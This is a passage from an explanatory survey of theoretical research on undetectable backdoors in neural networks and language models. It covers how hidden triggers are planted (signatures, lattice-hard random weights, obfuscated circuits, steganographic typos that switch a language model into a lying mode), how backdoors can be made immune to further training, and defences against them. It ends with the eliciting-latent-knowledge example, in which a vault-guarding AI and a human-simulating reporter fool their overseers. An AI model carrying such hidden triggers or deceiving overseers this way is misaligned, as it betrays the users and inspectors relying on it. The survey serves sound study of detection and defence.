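for a secret vector $s$ and a little random noise $e$, where "mod 1" means keeping only the part after the decimal point. The solver has to say which. Keeping only those pairs of the second kind in which $z$ is close to $\tfrac12$ leaves exactly the pancake-shaped vectors that the firm needs. In 2021, Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang proved that CLWE is at least as hard as certain problems about short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, which cryptographers believe to be infeasible even for quantum computers. Earlier researchers had found backdoors with spectral methods, which search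 data for directions of unusual variation. To find this one, such a method would have to solve those lattice problems along the way.

The bank could ask for a cryptographic proof that the firm ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The firm could provide a valid proof and still plant the backdoor, because the backdoor comes entirely from the random numbers.

Goldwasser and colleagues give a second construction for networks whose hidden layer consists of ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The firm draws first-layer weights that vary slightly more than usual along one secret direction, which involves only a few of the input's entries. Moving an application along this direction feeds larger numbers into the ReLUs and raises the network's output. Finding the direction is a case of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). The evidence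 that this is hard comes from a conjecture about finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random graph.

### What the key is worth

In the cosine construction, the difference between an altered application and the original is the backdoor key. A customer who compares the two can therefore alter every other application as well, which is a flaw for anyone selling use of the backdoor. The signature backdoor can't be replicated this way, but it is visible in the weights, while the cosine backdoor is undetectable.

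It also has a more serious flaw. Goldwasser and colleagues argued that their backdoor needs a much smaller change to the input than naturally occurring adversarial examples do. But Bogdanov and colleagues report that someone without the key can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the key provides, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

A rough calculation suggests why. Changing a single entry of the input by 1 shifts the angle inside each cosine by $2\pi$ times a number drawn from the bell curve. A typical shift is about one full turn, which scrambles the terms. Unless the new input lies near training examples, the new decision is close to a coin toss, so a few random attempts should be enough to flip it. The key, in contrast, changes many entries at once and has a length of at least 2.

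The theorem is still correct, since nobody can efficiently tell whether the firm tampered with the random numbers. But anyone could manipulate the classifier the bank buys, even if the firm had not tampered with it. Showing that a backdoor is dangerous therefore requires proving both that it is undetectable and that the key lets its holder do something others cannot.

### Making every honest model unreadable

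The signature backdoor passes this second test, so a natural idea is to keep it and hide how it works. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but its code is very hard to understand. Its best-known formal version is indistinguishability obfuscation. Suppose two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, and one of them is chosen and obfuscated. The obfuscation is secure if no efficient algorithm can identify the chosen circuit noticeably better than by guessing.

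Goldwasser and colleagues considered this use of obfuscation and judged its guarantee too weak for white-box undetectability. Ordinary training does not produce obfuscated programs, so an obfuscated classifier would stand out. The guarantee also does not apply directly to the clean and backdoored classifiers, because they give different outputs on some inputs.

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) deal with the first obstacle by changing the definition of an honest firm. Their honest firm trains a network by any method it likes, converts it into a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. They argue that firms have reasons to do this, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping private training data from leaking through the weights. A malicious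 firm does the same but adds a backdoor just before the obfuscation.

To deal with the second obstacle, they use a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random string. The malicious firm picks a secret seed of $\lambda$ bits, stretches it to $2\lambda$ bits and stores the result in the circuit. It then adds a rule: if the least significant digits of an input contain a seed that stretches to the stored string, switch to the other behaviour. Undetectability follows in three steps:

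1. Replace the stored string with a truly random one. No efficient detector will notice, because noticing would mean telling the generator's output from random bits.
2. There are $2^{2\lambda}$ possible strings of that length but only $2^\lambda$ seeds. The chance that any seed at all stretches to the random string is therefore at most $2^{-\lambda}$, and the rule can almost certainly never fire.
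3. A circuit with a rule that never fires gives the same output as the clean circuit on every input. Once both circuits have the same size, indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees that no efficient detector can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

The backdoored model therefore looks like the model with the dead rule, which looks like the clean one. The firm could not replace the generator with just any hard puzzle. It needs one that is too hard for whatever detector the bank uses, and some families of puzzles contain hard examples but offer no way to pick one that is hard for every solver.

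Kalavasis and colleagues also require a valid signature on the rest of the input, so a customer who learns the seed from one altered application cannot reuse it on another. The resulting backdoor is white-box undetectable and non-replicable, and the construction works with any training method followed by obfuscation.

Kalavasis and colleagues extend the construction to language models, where it comes closest to hidden deception. The delivered model contains an honest model and a malicious one that could lie, and a secret message in the prompt switches from the first to the second. Text has no insignificant digits to hold the message, so the attacker needs steganography, which hides one message inside another. The paper illustrates this with deliberate typos, where a misspelt word stands for 1 and a correctly spelt one for 0. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that a suitable steganographic method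 exists and do not construct one. They also leave open how to define non-replicability for language models.

The theorem's weak point is that it treats a clean obfuscated model as the honest alternative to a backdoored obfuscated one. The bank could refuse to buy either. An obfuscated network would look nothing like the result of ordinary training, so an inspector would at least know that the firm had obfuscated it. Obfuscated code might look suspicious, as Quanta Magazine notes, but it would give a malicious trainer plausible deniability. The trainer would lose that deniability if no honest developer used obfuscation. Obfuscation is also so inefficient that Bogdanov and colleagues consider these constructions far from practical, and Kalavasis and colleagues describe their own as purely theoretical. Whether a weaker, more efficient cryptographic tool could replace indistinguishability obfuscation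 is an open question.

### Hiding a key in a deep network

Bogdanov and colleagues manage without obfuscation. Their theorem on statistically undetectable backdoors, from July 2026, covers deep networks that satisfy three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the $n$ input numbers by a matrix of random Gaussian numbers to produce $m$ numbers, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$. Training never changes this matrix.
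- The remaining layers preserve distances to within fixed factors. Two points that are close together when they enter these layers come out close together, and two that are far apart come out far apart. The ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest is the distortion, $\beta$.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, like pixel values from 0 to 255.

All three constraints have some precedent in practice. Engineers use random matrices to compress data because these matrices roughly preserve the distances between data points, and some researchers limit how much each layer can stretch distances to make networks more robust. But the second constraint excludes most classifiers. A loan classifier, for example, outputs only yes or no, so many very different applications must get the same output.

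This backdoor makes two different inputs produce nearly identical outputs, whereas the earlier ones make two similar inputs receive different decisions. An attacker could use it to create a false match in a system that compares images by comparing the network's outputs.

To plant the backdoor, the trainer picks a random vector $z$ whose $n$ entries are all $+1$ or $-1$. The trainer then draws each row of the matrix $A$ from a Gaussian distribution, on the condition that the row's inner product with $z$ is almost zero, roughly $2^{-n/m}$ times its usual size. This makes $Az$ almost zero, so $A(x+z)$ is almost equal to $Ax$ for any input $x$. The later layers cannot amplify this small difference much, so adding $z$ to the input barely changes the output.

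The reason this leaves so little trace is a matter of counting. An honest matrix comes with no chosen $z$, but there are $2^n$ vectors of $+1$s and $-1$s to try. For any one of them, the probability that all $m$ inner products are this small is about $(2^{-n/m})^m=2^{-n}$. On average, then, an honest matrix has about one such vector, and allowing slightly larger inner products gives it many. Choosing $z$ first does not create a new kind of matrix. It only makes matrices with more of these vectors than average somewhat more likely to come up. Most of the proof consists of showing that the number of such vectors varies little from one matrix to the next. It follows that the total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks is of order

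$$\sqrt{m/n},$$

up to a logarithmic factor.

This is small if $m$ is much smaller than $n$, but it isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe a fast test that exploits it. Each row of a backdoored matrix has almost no component in the direction of $z$, so the squares of the matrix's entries add up to slightly less than they would in an honest matrix. Suppose that $n$ is 10,000 and $m$ is 100. The squares in an honest matrix add up to about 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,400, and a backdoor lowers the expected total by 100. If a network is equally likely to be honest or backdoored, this test will classify it correctly about 51.4% of the time. No other test can do much better, whatever its computing power, because the theorem limits every test to the same order of magnitude, up to the logarithmic factor. But evidence accumulates across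 networks, so an inspector with about 2,000 independently built networks from the same firm would probably see that their totals were too low on average.

### How strong the hidden key is

Having seen the problem with the 2022 construction, Bogdanov and colleagues measure what their key is worth. The strength of a backdoor is a ratio. Its numerator is the smallest difference between two outputs that an efficient attacker can achieve without the key, using any two inputs. Its denominator is the largest difference that can remain when the trainer adds $z$ to an input. A strength above 1 means that the key gives its holder an ability that others lack. They prove that the strength is at least of order

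$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\,\beta},$$

again up to logarithmic factors. With the same numbers as before, $2^{n/m}$ is about $10^{30}$ and $\sqrt{nm}$ is 1,000, so the strength is about $10^{27}$ if the later layers cause no distortion.

Adding layers reduces this figure. Many networks use a variant of the ReLU that multiplies negative inputs by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero, and each layer of these units can increase the distortion a hundredfold. Ten layers would bring the guaranteed strength down to about $10^7$, and fifteen would bring it below 1. The guarantee can still grow exponentially in deep networks, but only if the input grows along with the depth.

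This part of the theorem does rely on a hardness assumption. Without the key, finding two inputs with nearly equal outputs means finding a vector of small integers that $A$ sends almost to zero, which is as hard as the lattice problems behind much of modern cryptography. The 2022 construction relies on a lattice assumption to hide the backdoor's existence. In this one, the backdoor would stay hidden even if the assumption were false, but anyone might then be able to find a key.

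The experiments by Bogdanov and colleagues are less conclusive than the theorem. In one, they trained a network on small pictures of clothing, with a first layer that compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers. Adding a scaled-up version of $z$ to a picture of an ankle boot changed the network's output less than replacing the picture with one of another boot. But the theorem guarantees nothing at this size, because $2^{n/m}$ is about 8 and the formula divides it by about 450 even before accounting for distortion. The test based on sums of squares would also be right about 58% of the time.

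In another experiment, Bogdanov and colleagues planted keys in matrices that compress 100 numbers to 10, 20 or 30. The key made the output roughly a billion times smaller than the best general-purpose algorithm they tested could. But keys this strong practically never occur in matrices of that size without a planted key, so a detector with unlimited computing power could identify the planted ones. The researchers think it plausible that efficient detectors would still fail, but leave the question open.

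According to their survey of related work, two other 2026 papers describe attacks on practical image classifiers, using computational or empirical notions of undetectability instead of statistical closeness. One gives a result based on sparse PCA for pre-trained classifiers, and the other reports experiments in which its backdoor withstood several defences.

### A secret about the model

An inspector with unlimited computing power could detect both kinds of backdoor. In the cosine network, the inspector would find a direction in which the first-layer weights form thin layers, a pattern that honest weights would almost never show. In the obfuscated network, the inspector could try every input and eventually find one that switches the behaviour, while the clean version has no such input. Both backdoors change the model, but under a hardness assumption no efficient detector can find the change.

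In the deep network with the frozen first layer, finding $z$ would prove little, since honest networks usually contain a similar vector. An honest trainer and a malicious one could even deliver networks with the same weights, and the only difference would be that the malicious trainer had a copy of $z$. The backdoor then consists of knowing $z$, and no method of inspecting the weights would reveal whether anyone does. Evidence would have to come from outside the model, such as records of how the trainer generated the random numbers.

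This limits what the theorem can imply about deception. If honest and altered models have nearly the same distribution, any property of a model must be nearly as common among the honest ones as among the altered ones. That includes the property of telling the truth until a trigger appears and then lying. A trainer could not add this behaviour to models that would otherwise lack it and keep the change statistically undetectable. The alteration would have to be one that only computational limits conceal, as with signatures or obfuscation. (Whether ordinary training could produce concealment of this kind without a malicious trainer is a separate question.)

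Bogdanov and colleagues point out that a developer could also plant $z$ for a legitimate purpose, to prove later who trained the network. The developer would publish $z$, and anyone could run the network on $z$ and on an input of all zeros to check that the outputs nearly match. Since nobody else could feasibly have found such a vector, publishing it would be strong evidence that the developer built the first layer.

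## Defences that do not need to find the backdoor in advance

The bank from the earlier examples needs the right decision on each application, which doesn't strictly require knowing whether its model contains a backdoor. It could judge each application as it arrives and refuse to act on suspicious ones, or it could treat every model or every answer in a way that would remove the effect of any backdoor. Theorists have proved that both approaches can work and that both have limits.

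### A game with four moves

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study runtime detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. The game uses a fixed class of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all networks of a certain size.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of ordinary inputs and an original function $f$ from the class.
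2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees $x^*$ and chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the class. It must disagree with $f$ on the trigger, and it may disagree with $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs.
4. A coin toss decides what the defender receives: either $f$ with a fresh random input, or $f^*$ with $x^*$. The defender has to say which.

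The defender gets a full description of the function and can run it on any number of random inputs, but never sees the other function. A defender that guesses at random wins half the time. If the attacker cannot find an $f^*$ that meets the conditions, the defender wins whenever the coin toss selects $f^*$.

The order of the moves matters. Suppose the attacker could pick the trigger, or at least see it before choosing $f$. Let all $n$-bit inputs be equally likely, and let the class consist of the functions $1_a$, each of which outputs 1 on the input $a$ and 0 on all others. The attacker picks a random trigger $x^*$ and another random input $b$, then sets $f=1_{x^*}$ and $f^*=1_b$. These functions disagree on only two of the $2^n$ inputs. The defender receives either $1_{x^*}$ with a fresh random input, or $1_b$ with $x^*$. Either way, it has a function that outputs 1 on one random input,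 together with a second, independent random input, so no detector can do better than a coin toss.

The attacker broke the rules by starting with a function that was unusual at the trigger and replacing it with one that was not. Under the rules, the attacker must choose some $f=1_a$ before the trigger $x^*$ is drawn at random. The trigger then almost certainly differs from $a$, so $f$ outputs 0 on it. The backdoored function must therefore output 1 on the trigger, and $1_{x^*}$ is the only function in the class that does. The defender can run the function on the input it was given and report a backdoor if the output is 1. This fails with probability $2^{-n}$.

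The rule also limits the results to triggers drawn from the ordinary inputs, which are simply ordinary inputs that get the wrong answer. The results don't cover the signature backdoor, which is triggered by signed loan applications, because ordinary applications practically never contain a valid signature.

### VC dimension

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class is. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs with 0s and 1s, some function in the class produces those labels. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

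Rules of the form "approve if income exceeds $t$" have VC dimension 1. For any one applicant, some such rule approves and another rejects, but no such rule approves the poorer of two applicants and rejects the richer. The functions $1_a$ also have VC dimension 1, since none of them outputs 1 on two different inputs.

Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the class. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with probability at least

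$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-15\,d\varepsilon\right)$$

against every attacker, and that no defender can guarantee more than

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\tfrac12(d-1)\varepsilon\right).$$

The defender's chance of winning therefore approaches 1 if and only if the trigger rate $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$. The theorem's main statement omits the constants needed for a numerical estimate, but they are given in the appendix proof.

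Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000. With a trigger rate of one in a million, the best defender wins between 98.5% and 99.95% of the time. With a rate of one in a thousand, it wins at most 50.05% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing. With a rate of one in 10,000, the theorem shows only that it wins between 50% and 95% of the time.

### Relearning the function

The defender has a function $f'$ and an input $x'$. It wants to compare $f'(x')$ with the original function's output on $x'$, which it does not know. The two outputs agree if $f'$ is the original and differ if $f'$ is backdoored.

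The defender estimates the original answer by learning a new function from random examples labelled by $f'$. David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published a suitable method in 1994. Given $m-1$ correctly labelled examples, it predicts the label of a fresh random input with an error rate of at most $d/m$. But if $f'$ is backdoored, some of its labels may be wrong. Using more examples makes the prediction more accurate, but also makes the sample more likely to contain a wrong label.

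The proof uses samples of about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ examples, which is 200,000 for a trigger rate of one in a million. At most a fifth of such samples contain a wrong label. With a VC dimension of 1,000, a prediction from a clean sample is wrong at most 0.5% of the time. The defender repeats this with many fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions.

Voting nearly eliminates failures caused by wrong labels, because those labels affect only a minority of the samples. It does not help with inputs on which the learning method is usually wrong. Such inputs cause false alarms in at most 1% of the honest cases and missed triggers in at most 2% of the backdoored ones, which average to the 1.5% in the guarantee. This step also relies on the trigger being random, because the 0.5% error rate is an average over ordinary inputs. An attacker who could choose the trigger would choose an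 input that the method gets wrong.

In the proof of the other half of the theorem, the attacker picks 1,000 inputs that the class shatters, makes them about equally likely, and labels them by tossing coins. To insert the backdoor, the attacker flips only the trigger's label. Every labelling was equally likely, so the defender cannot tell the flipped labelling from an original one, and the other 999 labels carry no information about the trigger's correct label. Flipping one label is within the allowance if $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller, the attacker has to make these inputs rarer and give the remaining probability to a single input that is never the trigger, so the defender is in doubt less often.

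### Rare triggers and large networks

Rarer triggers are easier to remove by relearning the function, even though they are harder to find by testing. An attacker who wants to change very few answers needs a function that behaves unusually in one spot, and relearning smooths that spot out.

How rare the trigger must be depends on the size of the network. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, works with networks whose VC dimension is polynomial in their number of parameters, and notes that this makes such bounds loose for current language models. If a network with ten billion parameters had a VC dimension of ten billion, for example, the guarantee would rise above 50% only at trigger rates below about 1 in 300 billion. It would reach 98.5% at 1 in 10 trillion and 99.9% at 1 in 141 trillion, the rate for the ten-letter password. At trigger rates of 1 in 10 billion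 or higher, the worst attacker would reduce even an unlimited defender to guessing.

In that worst case, the original function would have to be a network that has memorised ten billion coin tosses, which no one would deploy. Networks trained on real data are presumably a much less flexible class, so a defender might do considerably better with them. The practical obstacles are that each vote would take two trillion examples at a trigger rate of 1 in 10 trillion, and that the learning method needs exponential time.

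Christiano and colleagues also give a variant that avoids relearning. The defender draws one random function near $f'$ and compares the two functions' outputs on $x'$. The probability of drawing a function falls exponentially as its disagreement with $f'$ grows. With a suitable starting distribution over the class, the guarantee is the same up to a logarithmic factor. They suggest approximating the neighbourhood by adding random noise to the network's weights. The defender can also check whether the method is accurate for a particular model, without relying on the worst case for the class, by measuring how often such neighbours disagree with $f'$ on ordinary inputs.

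### Defenders with limited time

An efficient defender must run in polynomial time, and it only has to work when the trigger rate is below one over some polynomial. Any class with an efficient learning algorithm also has an efficient defender, because the learning algorithm can replace the exponential-time method in the vote.

Some collections of functions can be defended even though they cannot be learned efficiently. A suitably large collection of random functions is one example, because any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs. The attacker therefore has no backdoored function $f^*$ close enough to the original $f$, and the defender can accept everything. Christiano and colleagues prove this with a random function that every program can consult. They conjecture that it also holds for ordinary programs if one-way functions exist.

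If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The proof uses a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. The key must also be "puncturable" at $x^*$. A punctured key can be used to compute the function everywhere except at $x^*$ and gives an efficient observer no useful information about the value there.

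The attacker's original function $f$ is an obfuscated circuit containing the full key. The backdoored function $f^*$ is an obfuscated circuit containing the punctured key and, written in separately, the wrong value for $x^*$. To show that $f$ with a random input looks the same as $f^*$ with the trigger, the proof gets from one to the other in three steps:

1. Swap the random input for $x^*$. The attacker chose $f$ before chance drew $x^*$, so $x^*$ is just another random input as far as $f$ is concerned.
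2. Swap $f$ for an obfuscated circuit with the punctured key and the right value for $x^*$. This circuit gives the same output as $f$ on every input, so obfuscation hides the swap.
3. Change the stored value from right to wrong. Someone who has only the punctured key cannot efficiently tell which value is right, so this change is hidden too.

If an efficient defender could tell the first pair from the last, it could detect at least one of these steps.

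The limit is purely computational. A defender with unlimited computing power would almost always win, because the two functions differ on one input in $2^n$ while the VC dimension of polynomial-size circuits grows only polynomially. The original function is also unusual, since it is an obfuscated source of pseudorandom bits and would be no use as, say, a loan classifier. The theorem rules out an efficient defence that works for every circuit, but leaves open whether one exists for circuits that do something useful.

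### Checking the depth of a leaf

Decision trees have a defence that requires no learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, goes left or right depending on its value, and outputs the label of the leaf it reaches. If all inputs are equally likely, the share that reaches any given leaf is $2^{-k}$, where the depth $k$ is the number of different bits checked on the way there. The defender runs the tree on the given input and raises an alarm if the leaf is too deep.

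Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the alarm goes off at depth 17 or more. Fewer than 1 in 100,000 inputs reach any particular leaf that deep, so even if all 1,000 leaves were that deep, fewer than 1% of inputs would set off a false alarm.

To see why the defence catches triggers, suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth $k$ in the original tree and at depth $l$ in the backdoored one. Any input that matches the trigger on every bit checked along either path reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on that input too. There are at most $k+l$ such bits, so the trees disagree on at least $2^{-(k+l)}$ of all inputs. If the attacker may change only 1 answer in 10 billion, $k+l$ must be at least 34. A random trigger almost always reaches a leaf at depth 16 or less in the original tree, in which case its leaf in the backdoored tree is at depth 18 or more.

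Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic. It runs the tree only on the input in question and relies on how the tree computes its answer. Relearning uses only the function's outputs. The researchers are interested in mechanistic defences partly because, if a model learned to behave well only in training, a defence that relies on learning might reproduce the problem.

It is tempting to extend the idea to Boolean formulas, which combine input bits with AND and OR gates. A defender could look at the bits entering each gate and raise an alarm if some gate receives a combination that random inputs rarely produce. Thomas Read found a counterexample. With four input bits, the original formula is $x_4x_3$ (writing AND as multiplication), and the backdoored one is

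$$f^*=\big((x_1\lor x_4x_2)\,x_2\;\lor\;x_4x_3\big)\,x_3.$$

This multiplies out to $x_1x_2x_3\lor x_4x_3$. The two formulas disagree only when the first three bits are 1 and the last is 0. The same pattern works for any number of bits $n$, with a trigger that makes up 1 in $2^n$ inputs. Yet each gate in the nested version receives every combination of its input bits on at least one in eight random inputs, so nothing unusual happens at any gate when the trigger arrives.

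In the multiplied-out version, the term $x_1x_2\cdots x_{n-1}$ would reveal the backdoor because it is almost never 1. A defender might therefore have to rewrite the formula before inspecting it. But simplifying a formula as far as possible is hard in general, and it is not known whether Boolean formulas have an efficient defence.

### Backdoors planted through training data

The circuit theorem assumes an attacker who writes the function directly, but many real attackers can only add bad examples to the training data. Kaneko proves that this seriously limits them if the secret condition that makes an input a trigger can reach the model only through the labels of those examples. A training run that installs such a condition has learned it from examples, so a defender who has as many labelled examples, drawn the same way, can repeat the training and use the resulting model to recognise triggers.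 If a condition is too hard to learn, training on labels cannot install it.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Installing the backdoor and reconstructing its trigger condition both succeeded when the condition depended on a single secret position in the input. Both stayed at chance when the key was fully random, which made recovering the condition a lattice-type problem.

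The defender needs examples of triggers, which it usually lacks. Kaneko states explicitly that access to the weights does not supply them. They might come from an investigation after an attack, for instance, in which case the result would help to stop the next one. The theorem also does not cover attackers who use the secret to craft the training inputs themselves, or who tamper with the weights or the random numbers.

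### Supervising or continuing the training

Since detection can fail, several researchers have turned to methods that remove a backdoor without finding it. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, a 2026 paper on image classifiers, recommends this direction after an experiment in which three detectors barely beat guessing. Their mean advantage was 0.12, while the backdoor worked at least 93% of the time.

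The bank could start by securing the training. A cryptographic proof that the firm ran the agreed algorithm gives little protection if the firm can choose the random numbers, as in the cosine backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies in their 2022 paper: the bank can supply the random numbers, the firm can prove that it sampled them properly, or a group of servers can generate them jointly. In a typical joint protocol, each server commits to a random string before seeing the others', and the servers then combine the strings, so the result is random if at least one server is honest.

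Verified training has two drawbacks. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. More seriously, the method works only if the bank already knows which algorithm it wants and is just renting computing power. A bank that hires the firm for its expertise has no agreed algorithm to check the training against, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case for future work.

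The bank could instead accept the model and train it a little further, hoping to disrupt any backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a malicious firm can prevent further training from doing so. They convert any network into one that computes the same function but does not change under gradient descent, whatever the bank trains it to do. The converted network has one extra layer and is larger by at most a constant factor. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how the loss would change if that weight alone moved slightly. The converted network has enough redundancy that moving any single weight leaves its output unchanged, so every adjustment is zero.

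A bank that tried to train such a network would notice that the training had no effect, which is suspicious in itself. The construction therefore works best against customers who don't look closely. It is not known whether the cosine and ReLU backdoors, which do survive inspection of the weights, can also be made to survive further training.

### Adding noise to the input

The bank can also use randomised smoothing, which leaves the model unchanged. The bank runs the model on randomly altered copies of each application, as in the first loan example, and averages the results. The altered copies of two similar applications largely overlap, so their averages are nearly the same. A small change to an application therefore cannot flip the decision, however maliciously the firm designed the model.

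The averaged decisions stay accurate only if the right answer also varies smoothly from one application to the next. The bank can check their accuracy on past applications. More noise protects against larger alterations but makes the decisions worse.

The bank therefore has to know roughly how much a trigger alters the input. If the firm learns how much noise the bank adds, it can design a backdoor whose trigger alters the input more. It can also encode the signature with an error-correcting code, so that the signature check still succeeds on the noisy copies. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that, in the extreme case, the noise needed to neutralise the backdoor could make the model useless.

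Smoothing also fails against an attacker who targets particular inputs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical tax authority whose fraud model contains a secret list of favoured people. The supplier can corrupt the model's answers for a favoured person's tax return and for every input close to it. All the noisy copies of that return then get the corrupted answer, and the model's overall accuracy hardly changes because the affected region is tiny.

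There is formal evidence that waiting for the input can help a defender. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) constructs a task on which no fixed, published model can withstand certain attackers, even if its trainer had more computing power than they do. A defender with the same training budget can withstand much stronger attackers by doing some extra computation after the inputs arrive. The task is artificial and relies on heavy cryptography. The result concerns hostile inputs to an honestly trained model, and nobody has proved an equivalent for planted backdoors.

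### Recovering a clean answer

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid the problem of corrupted neighbourhoods by querying the model far away from the input. They build on an idea from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. For example, a program $P$ might add and subtract numbers modulo $n$ but give wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. We can compute $x+y$ by picking a random number $u$, using $P$ to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then using $P$ again to add the results. If each of the three calls is wrong 15% of the time, the final answer is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with fresh values of $u$ and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, without identifying which inputs $P$ gets wrong.

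Applying this to backdoors first requires a definition of a clean answer. The user names a distribution of models that they would be happy to use, such as the output of an honest training run. A defence is secure if its results are essentially the same as those of a model from this distribution, whatever model the supplier delivered, provided that the delivered model is accurate on average, which the user can test. The defence must also use fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the user could do that instead.

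In the runtime game, the attacker chooses the original function, but the trigger is random. Here, the attacker can choose both the model and the input to exploit, but not the right answers. The defence can handle this only if the right answers have a particular structure, and the paper gives defences for three kinds of structure.

The first defence is for yes/no functions of $n$ bits, with all inputs equally likely. Every such function is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity records whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. Suppose that the weight of every parity in the correct function is either zero or at least $\tau$. If the delivered model is accurate enough, its weights are all close to the correct ones, so the parities with large weights are the same in both functions. A known algorithm finds them by querying the model. The user then discards the model and estimates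 the weights from fresh, honest examples. The attacker's choices don't affect the result, because any sufficiently accurate model yields the same list of parities.

The theorem covers decision trees whose depth is at most the logarithm of $n$. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn some of these trees from random examples alone. If they are right, cleaning a delivered model can take much less computation than training one. But for trees of depth 10 on 1,024 bits, the theorem requires the delivered model to be wrong on at most about 1 input in 38 million. Confirming that with 95% confidence would take more than 100 million labelled examples without a single error, by the formula for rare triggers.

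The second kind is a linear function of $n$ real numbers, with inputs spread evenly over a bounded convex region. To get a clean answer for an input $x^*$, the defence picks two random points on a straight line with $x^*$, queries the model at both, and extends the line through the two outputs to $x^*$. It does this repeatedly and takes the median. It chooses the points so that each one, taken separately, is a typical random input, so a model that is accurate on average will usually be right about both, even if the attacker has corrupted everything near $x^*$. The number of queries does not grow with $n$, and the defence needs no labelled examples.

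This defence loses precision because, in high dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume lies close to its edge. If $x^*$ is the centre of a 100-dimensional ball, both random points will typically be near the surface, at distances from the centre that differ by only about 1% of the radius. Extending the line from there back to the centre magnifies small errors in the outputs roughly a hundredfold. The attacker can also steer the final answer within this margin of error. A refined version prevents systematic bias if the noise in the true labels is benign, but it needs some labelled examples.

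The method for the third kind, polynomials of degree $k$, is similar. It takes $k+1$ points on a line and fits a curve through the outputs. The errors can grow by a factor of order $(nk^2)^k$, so the method is practical only for low degrees.

Some structure of this sort is unavoidable. If the correct answers follow no pattern, the model's outputs on other inputs do not help with $x^*$. A 2009 theorem of Vitaly Feldman implies that a defence that has to work for every distribution of inputs cannot in general beat training from scratch by much, even if the delivered model is perfect and the user may query it freely. This limit applies to defences that only query the model; reading the weights might help. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary. Protecting the users of a language model in this way would require finding a comparable structure in the correct answers to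 their questions, and those answers are unlikely to be a low-degree polynomial of the text.

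## Translating what a model knows into human terms

The backdoor results concern models that somebody has tampered with, but a model can also mislead people without any tampering. This can happen if the model has worked out something people cannot see and has learned in training to give answers that look right to them. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting such a model to report what it has worked out.

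### A diamond, a camera and a reporter

Christiano and colleagues introduced the problem in their 2021 report with a story about a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system protects the diamond by operating the vault's machinery, often in ways too complicated for people to follow. It relies on a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would record next. The system searches many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

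Some of those sequences might swap the diamond for a fake, or let a robber put up a screen showing a picture of it. The footage would look as good as if the diamond were safe. But the predictor "knows" about the tampering in the sense that it could not have predicted the footage correctly without representing the tampering somewhere in its computation, because the tampering is why the camera still shows a diamond.

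The proposed remedy is a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Its developers can train it only on cases where people know the right answer. They might use recordings in which a weak AI operates the vault and its attempts at tampering are obvious. They hope the reporter will keep answering correctly when a stronger AI does something nobody can understand.

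This training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator takes what the predictor has computed about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe, and gives that as its answer. Here is how each would answer the question about the pedestal:

| What happens | What the footage shows | What a person would answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
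|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes (right) | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No (right) | No | No |
| A robber takes it behind a screen showing a picture of it | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

Only the first two rows can supply reliable labels, and there the two reporters give the same answers. They fit the training data equally well, and more labels of the same kind would not distinguish them. If a few cases like the third row are included with the wrong label, the human simulator will fit the data better, because it reproduces the mistake. The search would then favour plans that fool people, since those plans would produce both good footage and reassuring answers.

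### Two models of one world

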